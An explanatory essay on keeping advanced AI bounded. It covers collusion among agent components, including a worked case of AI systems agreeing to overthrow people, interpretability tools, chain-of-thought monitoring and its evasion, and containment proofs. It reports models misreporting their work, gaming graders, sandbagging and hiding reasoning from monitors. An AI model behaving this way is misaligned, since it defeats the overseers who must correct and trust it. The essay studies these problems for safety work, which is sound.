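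Ngo has a similar worry about the component that assigns work to the others. To combine services for an unfamiliar project, it would need broad knowledge and have to plan and monitor over long periods, so it would be hard to keep its task bounded. Designers could divide this job too, in which case Ngo suspects the real disagreement is whether the divided version could compete with an undivided one.

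Soares expects undivided AI systems to improve so quickly that they would end the world before people with divided ones could prevent it. This forecast is about speed, so it could be right even if open agencies were perfectly safe for the people who use them.

### Collusion among the components

Components can't check each other if they cooperate to deceive people. Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent such collusion. Collusion is harder when many components have to take part and a single honest one would expose it. It is also harder when the components have different training, information and jobs, can't communicate freely, and don't remember earlier rounds.

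Suppose a dishonest plan has to get past ten critics, each with a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. If the critics are independent, the plan gets through about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). If they are ten copies of one model with the same information, they may all miss the same problem, and the plan could get through as often as half the time. Drexler accepts this and says designers should sometimes count copies as a single source.

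Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, replies that this underestimates systems much smarter than people. If 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, he sees "a certain hubris" in expecting to stop them by arranging their circumstances. They might not even need to communicate, because each could predict the others' reasoning and cooperate if it expected them to cooperate too.

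Giving the systems different goals may not prevent this. Suppose each of two systems values its own control at 1 and every other outcome at 0. They could agree to overthrow people and then toss a coin for control. The agreement is worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0 if people stay in charge, so both gain from it. If each system instead valued the other's control at −1, the coin toss would be worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and neither would gain from the agreement. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to train two systems with exactly opposed goals.

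Drexler would not accept the starting point of this calculation. A critic trained only to find faults in plans may place no value on controlling anything, in which case it would gain nothing from the agreement. Dividing the work into roles cannot show whether training reliably produces such critics, because that is a question about the model's internals.

Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about the burden of proof. Drexler claims only that some workable arrangement prevents collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. He thinks anyone who dismisses the whole approach should have to show that nearly every arrangement would lead to collusion. Yudkowsky agrees that some set of 20 superintelligent systems would not collude, but he doubts that developers could find such a set with current training methods. Drexler is right about the logic, and nobody has shown that collusion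 is inevitable. But knowing that a safe arrangement exists doesn't much help the owner of a particular system, who needs to know whether that system's components will collude.

Yudkowsky thinks the checking is itself dangerous, because systems that watch each other for deceit have to be good at thinking about minds and deception. He would rather build one system that thinks about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds, though he expects this would probably fail too. The alarm would require people to read the system's thoughts, at least roughly, while Drexler's design is meant to work even if they can't.

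Components can also collude without planning to deceive anyone. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating directly. Cutting the connections between such programs would not be enough to stop the collusion.

### What has happened since 2019

The part of Drexler's forecast about combining components has held up well. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes Biomni, a Stanford system in which one language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Individuals work this way too. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (January 2026), Jack Clark describes setting several research agents to work before a hike and returning to reports on subjects such as the price of solar panels and the politics of seatbelts. He thinks each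 report would have taken him about a week. The tasks were bounded, and he read the results himself. Clark works at Anthropic, which sells such agents, so his account is better evidence of what agents can do than of how most people use them.

Drexler was much less successful at predicting what the components would be. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, his report neglected *foundation models*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs, and gave the impression that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, people use one model for many of those tasks. Drexler says that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become.

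Drexler still expects specialised models to multiply, because of how training costs grow with model size. The computing required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computing. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore pay for about 100 models with 50 billion each, which would have ten times as many parameters in total. But someone would have to choose and check training material for 100 subjects, and he thinks a shortage of people who can do this has held specialisation back. The small models may also use much of their capacity learning the same basic things.

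The success of general models makes control harder, because narrowness used to be a safeguard. A program that can only schedule deliveries can't write a fraudulent email to the bank, but a general model doing the same job probably can. Safety then depends on what the model is permitted to do.

Commercial pressure may also weaken the human role. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the systems merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

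Drexler's report argues, however, that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. This is plausible for decisions that take months anyway, such as where to build a factory, but less so in share trading or war, where a rival that doesn't wait for human approval can act first. The report also argues that general agents would offer no compelling value over services. In 2023 Drexler conceded that language models might make such agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

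*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from around the start of 2026, argues that most "agentic" products organise bounded tasks and do not pursue their own goals. This fits Clark's research reports. It would not fit an agent whose owner tells it to make as much money as it can and leaves it running, and the same product may allow both uses. Clark expects to build "lieutenant agents" that assign work while he sleeps, to avoid wasting time. He would still set the general direction, but agents would choose many of the tasks.

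### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Suppose a company resists this pressure and keeps every role separate. Drexler says that specialised components can remain comprehensible even when their collective abilities, like those of a society, exceed human understanding. He considers this an advantage over a single opaque model, and it probably is. But the directors of the tyre factory could still have too much to read. If 500 agents each write 20 one-page reports a day, and a page takes two minutes to read, 42 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. The company would probably use an AI system to summarise the reports, and would then have to decide how far to trust the summaries.

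A clear report can also leave out the real reason for an action. A planning model might recommend the port site and give sensible reasons for it, even though something quite different led to the recommendation. The critics would see only the stated reasons. Someone would have to examine the model's internal computations to find the real ones.

The messages between components may become unreadable too. Drexler expects models to stop exchanging text and to pass each other *vectors*, lists of numbers taken from their internal processing, because these can carry ideas more efficiently than words. If so, people would lose the readable plans that make an open agency transparent. A company could insist on text at its most important interfaces, but this would slow its system down, and its competitors might not insist on text.

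Drexler also acknowledges that modular systems can create "new risks through novel combinations". A component that only coordinates others could direct enormous resources even if it had very little ability of its own. A regulator who tested the components one at a time might therefore judge it harmless.

Tomašev and colleagues would restrict which components can work together. In their sandbox economy, for example, an agent that runs code could contact one that retrieves data only through a slow, closely monitored gateway. To place the gateways, designers need some idea of which combinations are dangerous. A system with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three.

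## How far advanced AI can be understood

Most proposals to bound or divide AI systems assume that people will not fully understand the models inside. A mathematical result from 2026 supports this assumption. Researchers can still learn particular facts about a model, including some that its written answers leave out. This partial transparency could make boundaries easier to set and check.

### A limit on complete explanations

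Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that no AI system can meet all four of these conditions:

1. It works in a complex setting.
2. It performs well.
3. People have a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour.
4. The explanation is short enough for a person to understand.

The theorem relates three quantities, each of which is a number of bits:

- *Log perplexity* measures how poorly the system predicts the right output. If it gives the right output y a probability of Q(y|x) after the input x, its log perplexity is −log₂ Q(y|x). A probability of 1/8 scores three bits, and certainty scores zero.
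- *Explanation length* is the number of characters in the explanation, |e|, times the number of bits per character, L. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants.
- *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

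On average (written E) over the inputs and right outputs in the system's setting,

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI system.

This holds because a faithful explanation can help compress the right output. Suppose someone wants to send the output to a friend who already has the input. They could send the explanation, which the friend's computer uses to work out how probable each output is, and then a code that picks out the right one. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs a code of about three bits, since at most eight outputs can be that probable. The explanation and the code together work as a program for the right output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithmic term covers the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

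A hypothetical exam has a million yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts, and the answers follow no pattern. If we treat the whole exam as one input and the answer sheet as one output, the shortest program that produces the answer sheet is about a million bits long. The table ignores c and assumes seven bits per character and 2,000 characters per page.

| Probability the system gives each right answer | Log perplexity of the answer sheet | Minimum length of a faithful explanation |
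|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 bits | almost nothing |
| 90% | 152,000 bits | 61 pages |
| 99% | 14,500 bits | 70 pages |

A system that guesses at random can be explained in one line, "toss a coin", but an explanation of a system that has learned the answers must include nearly all of them. For a billion such facts, the explanation would take about 70,000 pages, longer than the written version of the Riemann proof.

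The limit is much weaker for a single short answer. A program can always produce an answer by copying it out, so the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A complete explanation of a general model, by contrast, is long because the model has learned so much.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a setting such as ordinary conversation. They infer that it is high from the fact that programs wrote text poorly until very large models arrived. The inference is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

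Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A short program could try every possible Lean proof in order of length until it found one that proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The shortest proof therefore counts as simple, even though the search might take longer than the age of the universe. A system could likewise have a short and faithful explanation that nobody has time to use.

The theorem covers only explanations that match all of a system's behaviour. It doesn't limit explanations that are nearly right, or short, accurate accounts of one property. For example, a clinic can still know that its program for classifying moles gives only two possible answers. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

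### Why networks may stay inscrutable

Some people expect neural networks to stay inscrutable because nobody designs their inner workings. Training makes small changes and keeps those that improve the results, whether or not a person could understand them. Stephen Wolfram, who studies simple programs with complicated behaviour, thinks that networks get much of their power from processes that are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can predict them in full without doing as much work as the processes themselves. If he is right, training that allowed only understandable mechanisms would produce weaker models.

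Some facts about an irreducible system can still be known. For example, we know that a pinball will end up at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its whole path in advance.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, worries that most of a network's *features*, internal patterns that stand for something, may be too rare for researchers to find. He compares them to dark matter. He notes that rare features matter less on the whole, but one of them could represent dangerous knowledge.

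Some features might also have no human equivalent. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue that an idealised network has more possible internal properties than there are finite descriptions. This is true but proves little, because most points on a ruler have no finite description either, and people can still measure lengths accurately enough for practical purposes. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use such distinctions.

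Researchers can locate a pattern in an AI system's internal activity without being able to say what it means. They can record when it is active, change it and see what happens. If an unnamed pattern regularly appeared just before an agent deleted files without permission, a monitor could sound an alarm whenever the pattern appeared. But today's monitors look for things people already have words for, such as deception, and could miss a danger that doesn't fit those words.

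An experiment on Claude suggests how much of a model's activity people can put into words. In July 2026 Anthropic described a small set of internal patterns that stand for words the model is reasoning with but has not written. When researchers stopped Claude from using these patterns, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning. This is fairly good news for oversight, since deliberate planning seems to depend on these patterns, which people can read. Most of the processing, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, happens outside them.

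### Turning internal numbers into sentences

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these into English:

1. They take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A modified copy of the model writes a short description of it.
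3. Another modified copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

A score of 0 means the rebuilt numbers are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. The finished versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of Claude's activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" before Claude had started the next one. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, the next line changed as they intended, often ending in "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that affected what Claude wrote.

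The method can also reveal things a model leaves out of its answers. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain this, but the descriptions referred to misleading the grader.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how often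 Claude believes it is in a test. On one safety test, the method found less awareness than Claude had stated in writing.

Anthropic also trained a model with a hidden motive of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. This made it do odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. AI auditors with the new tool found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. This is an improvement, but most attempts still failed.

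The descriptions often contain false details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text Claude was processing. Researchers can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning as easily. General themes are more reliable than details, especially when they recur at several points. The method also requires a lot of computation. It generates about 500 *tokens* (pieces of words) for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

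A description can also help to rebuild an activation without explaining it, just as a catalogue number is enough to find a painting without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) emphasises that the training goal doesn't require the text to be meaningful to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training the copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising them for drifting too far from normal language.

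*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that this mismatch has practical effects. The paper tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. Qwen identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the descriptions brought out knowledge that Qwen couldn't otherwise report. But after the first stage of training, results on some tests got worse even as the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate. Wording that helps to rebuild an activation may displace wording that would help an auditor.

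### Finding out why a model did something

Governing a system often requires knowing what caused its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes by editing prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a program containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)", Google's model Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

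They then tested whether tools that read activations could help predict the results of such edits. An AI predictor saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. Some predictors could also use one of three tools, including the natural language autoencoder.

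None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI system spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among the edits that made a difference, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

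Earlier tests in which these tools helped mostly used models that researchers had trained to hide something, so the tools may be better at finding a planted secret than at explaining an ordinary mistake. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The editing experiment revealed the cause of Gemma's mistake without access to its internals, so for some purposes a good experiment may be more useful than examining a model's internals.

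### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it takes much less work than decoding activations. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

Monitoring models' reasoning works only if they can't easily disguise it. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its chain of thought on request only 0.3 per cent of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered models' reasoning generally easy to monitor at that stage.

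Monitoring had become harder by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage they had requested without being noticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

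OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and most of the evasion happened because researchers had asked for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra probably behaved better, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of the difference could be misbehaviour they missed.

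Readable reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which evidence from inside a model and evidence from a monitor did not match. In work on security flaws, the researchers found signals inside the models that were related to the flaws, and removing these signals affected the models' behaviour. But a monitor given the reference answer did no better than it would have by always choosing the most common verdict. In work on factual questions, a monitor could tell when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact cause. A company can therefore show that its monitor works without showing that it understands the model.

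A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, so a monitor that checks only conclusions will approve a flawed argument that happens to reach the right one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines this problem using difficult physics questions. It also cites earlier research in which training models against a monitor led them to write reasoning that evaded it. For example, a model punished for writing "I will cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it down.

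Some newer designs would remove the text altogether. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines models that do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers, which is more efficient but leaves nothing for a person to read. Drexler's vectors would likewise make messages between components unreadable to people.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. For example, the model must be unable to do complex tasks without writing out its reasoning, and the monitor must detect harm when it appears. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

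### Building models that people can read

Developers could design models to be easier to understand from the start. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) calls for models built from separate modules, with few units active at once and a limit on how many meanings each unit can have. These models would also keep permanent records of their internal states for auditors. A regulator could then inspect the relevant modules of a lending model to check whether its decision rules complied with anti-discrimination law.

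Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes transformers whose units are sparse and distinct by construction, so researchers don't have to search for such units after training.

These restrictions may make a model less capable. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, though they think some designs may avoid it. Ngo's objection to dividing AI into services applies here too, since a network free to organise itself may outperform one that has to stay readable. Companies may then use the readable model only where a law or a customer requires it.

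The case for looking inside a model is strongest when it may have a hidden trigger. Suppose a model behaves well unless it sees one sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, so trying them all at a million a second would take over 300 years. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that testing from outside can rule out such triggers, and argue that without interpretability nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve. But the method has to suit the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put its own trigger into words, even when other techniques can detect it.

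Orgad and colleagues also think that interpretability has had too little practical effect. In one comparison, prompting or retraining a model was often better at changing its behaviour than interpretability methods were. Most of these methods also need access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for the most powerful commercial models. Orgad and colleagues propose judging the research by the decisions it makes possible.

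By this standard, natural language autoencoders have had some success. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

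### A machine and an official

No human official can provide the full transparency that some people demand from AI. If an examiner rejects a disability claim, nobody can check whether the reasons in the file are the ones that persuaded her, and she may not know herself. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI may eventually be easier to inspect than human officials, because researchers can examine a network's internal computations in ways they cannot examine a brain. He acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

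An agency can already keep a fixed copy of its AI system and run the same claim 30 times with a single fact changed, such as the claimant's postcode. This is an advantage over testing a human examiner, who can't forget the file and decide again.

This could reveal discrimination that an official's written reasons would hide. It would not by itself give the claimant an explanation or an appeal, which Marwala considers essential to a just decision. Caputo also warns that a system may cite factors that had nothing to do with its decision. The agency would have to test the system's stated reasons by changing the facts they mention.

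### Checking a single fact

Verifying one fact that matters for safety requires much less than understanding the whole system. In the invented exam, a faithful explanation took 70 pages, but whether the system has the answer to question 12 is a single yes or no. The theorem does not rule out verifying that.

A question with a short answer can still be hard to answer. Whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true is a yes-or-no question, but it took 167 years to settle. With AI models, the difficulty depends largely on whether people want to show that something is present or that it is absent.

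An unreliable tool can still show that something is present. An auditor with a 13 per cent chance of finding a hidden motive on each attempt would find it at least once in ten independent attempts about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The real figure could be lower, since attempts with the same tool are probably not independent. But one success gives the auditor something specific to confirm by other means, as the researchers did when they found the faulty translations.

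The auditor learns much less from ten failures, because the motive may be absent or may be in a part of the network that the tool reads badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that versions of their tool trained on a later layer of the model with the hidden motive did not reveal the motive, though they mentioned some of the odd habits it caused.

Boundaries are useful partly because it can be easier to check a limit on what an AI system can do than to show that the system lacks a harmful tendency. In the tyre factory, the bank can confirm from its own settings that the agent buying steel cannot spend more than £2 million. No existing tool can confirm that the agent has no tendency to look for a way round the limit, because that would require ruling out the tendency across the whole model and in every situation the agent might meet.

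## What can be proved about confinement and about systems built from safe parts

Better tools may eventually rule out harmful tendencies in particular models, but no tool could do this for every possible program. Some researchers go too far in concluding that nobody could ever reliably confine a superintelligent system, though the mathematics behind their conclusion does show what a reliable boundary has to give up. Other results show which guarantees about separate components still hold in the combined system.

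### Harm that no procedure can always predict

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

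Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will harm people. Someone could then take any harmless program T and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T.
2. When T stops, do something harmful.

The new program harms people only if T stops. The procedure would therefore reveal whether T stops, and Turing showed that no procedure can do that for every T.

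For example, a program might search for whole numbers that disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, and delete a hospital's records if it found any. This program is harmless, because there are no such numbers. But nobody could have been sure of that until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program on any input. Predicting whether the system will do harm would then require predicting whether each possible program will do harm on each possible input, so they conclude that containing it is impossible.

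Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disagree in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. They add that engineers could design even a very capable AI system not to run arbitrary programs. This has become harder to do since 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run new code.

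A gatekeeper could instead refuse to run any program that comes without a proof that it is harmless, so it would never have to decide the hard cases. In 1990 it would have refused the program that tries to disprove Fermat's Last Theorem. Today it could accept the same program with Wiles's proof attached.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. A gatekeeper that refuses to run some harmless programs fails the second half of that definition, but it still protects people. The theorem shows that such refusals are unavoidable. If every harmless program could be proved harmless, simulating a program while searching for a proof would eventually reveal either the harm or the proof. That would decide every case, which the theorem rules out.

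Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible but expect them always to have some error rate. But designers can choose which kind of error to allow. A gatekeeper that requires a proof of safety can limit its errors to refusing things that are safe, as long as its definition of harm is right and its proof checker works.

Many boundaries work without any prediction. An operator could stop the two-step program after an hour, or block the harmful step when it came, without knowing whether T would ever stop. In the tyre factory, the bank's £2 million cap works this way, because the bank checks each payment as it arrives. The impossibility proof itself relies on a boundary, since it assumes that running T is harmless because T is isolated from the outside world. But blocking an action requires recognising it, which is easy for an oversized payment and hard for a subtly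 misleading letter.

Turing's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so if it receives no new input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, someone could find out which by waiting, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and no one could wait for a program to go through them all.

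Alfonseca and colleagues are more convincing when they say that formal verification would not cover the problems people most want superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and poverty. A gatekeeper can't demand a proof that a plan for an epidemic is harmless without an exact definition of "harmless", and public health officials don't agree on one.

### Proof checking as a boundary

Mathematicians already accept a result only when it has been proved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

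According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt. They found the proof after 88 hours, having sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 740 years to read all of the output. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

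Nobody had to read those messages to rely on the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so people don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics. The checker is a boundary between the agents and what mathematicians accept, and it should reject a false argument however persuasive it is. But the checker did not limit what the agents did while they worked. For that, OpenAI isolated and monitored the agents, and gave them a stored copy of the internet to read.

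The check still depends on how the problem is stated, as the false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggests that a mistake of this kind is more likely than a fault in Lean itself. The author of a proof is less able to cheat when someone else has already stated what must be proved. The mathematicians had this considerable advantage here, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had published precise versions of the problem long before the agents existed.

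The checker can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used a bug in Lean to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof passed both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker.

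*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel had failed to check part of certain definitions, and the copy of Nanoda was a week out of date. Lean's developers (2026) warned in their release notes that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

This matters for any boundary that relies on several independent checks. Even if two checkers rarely make the same mistake by accident, an author can look for a bug in each and write one proof that exploits both bugs. AI models can help find them. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

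Mathematicians can recover from such failures quite easily, because they can fix the bug and check the proof file again. But a bank that discovers a bug in its payment checks may not be able to get the money back.

Proofs about software in use depend on even more assumptions. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes how ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a library for compressing data, and proved it correct in Lean. It also reports two bugs found despite the proofs. One would have let an attacker disable the program, which no requirement had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that the proofs relied on. In the discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a reader pointed out that neither bug was in the code that the proofs covered. This is true, but bugs outside that code can still crash a user's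 computer.

### The two watchmakers

Most large systems are too complicated for a single proof, so engineers would like to check the parts separately. In 1962, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a well-known argument for building things from parts, using a story about two watchmakers named Tempus and Hora.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. He therefore completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but each has only ten parts.

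Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a phone call each time either man adds a part. Simon used three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes:

- Tempus has to complete only one assembly per watch, compared with Hora's 111.
- Each interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and costs Hora about five, so Tempus loses 20 times as much.
- Tempus finishes only 44 attempts in a million, while Hora finishes about nine in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each finished assembly.

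Multiplying these gives 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, or about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

An exact count gives about half as much. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, works out Sₖ, the average number of steps needed to get k parts in place. A watchmaker first has to get k − 1 parts in place and then add one more, with a 1 per cent chance of having to start again. This means that

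Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + 1 + 0.01Sₖ,

and since S₀ = 0, it follows that

Sₖ = 100 × (1/0.99ᵏ − 1).

For Tempus, k is 1,000, so he needs 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each ten-part assembly, or 1,174 for the whole watch, so he is about 1,973 times as fast.

Simon got the second ratio wrong by comparing the work lost per interruption. He should have compared the average work per attempt, because most of Hora's attempts finish without an interruption. That average is about 100 parts for Tempus and nearly ten for Hora, so the ratio is about ten rather than 20.

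Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call is 0.1 per cent per part, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast.

Simon used the story to explain why so many complex things in nature consist of parts within parts. Such things usually have time to form only if they can form in stable stages. The argument explains how systems come to exist and doesn't show that they are safe. It does suggest that stable parts limit the damage from a single accident, since Hora never loses more than a few minutes' work to a phone call.

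Saltzer notes that Simon gives no arguments against dividing a system this way, and then gives several. A divided system may need more components or be unable to do something people need. The right division may also be hard to find among thousands that look just as plausible. Ngo doubts that people can divide up intelligent work for a similar reason.

### Parts that are nearly independent

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions within each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good but imperfect insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach the same temperature, but differences between rooms take much longer to disappear.

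Over a short period, each room therefore behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a long period, the others affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

Suppose temperature differences halve every ten minutes within a room and every 24 hours between rooms. After three hours, a 16-degree difference between two cubicles in the same room has practically disappeared, while a 16-degree difference between two rooms is still nearly 15 degrees. After a week, the difference between the rooms is about an eighth of a degree.

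Near-decomposability makes a system easier to study, since an engineer can examine one part without modelling the rest. But someone who tested the rooms for three hours might conclude that they were independent, then find a week later that they had all reached the same temperature. A brief test of one AI component could similarly miss a slow influence, such as notes that build up in a file that other components read.

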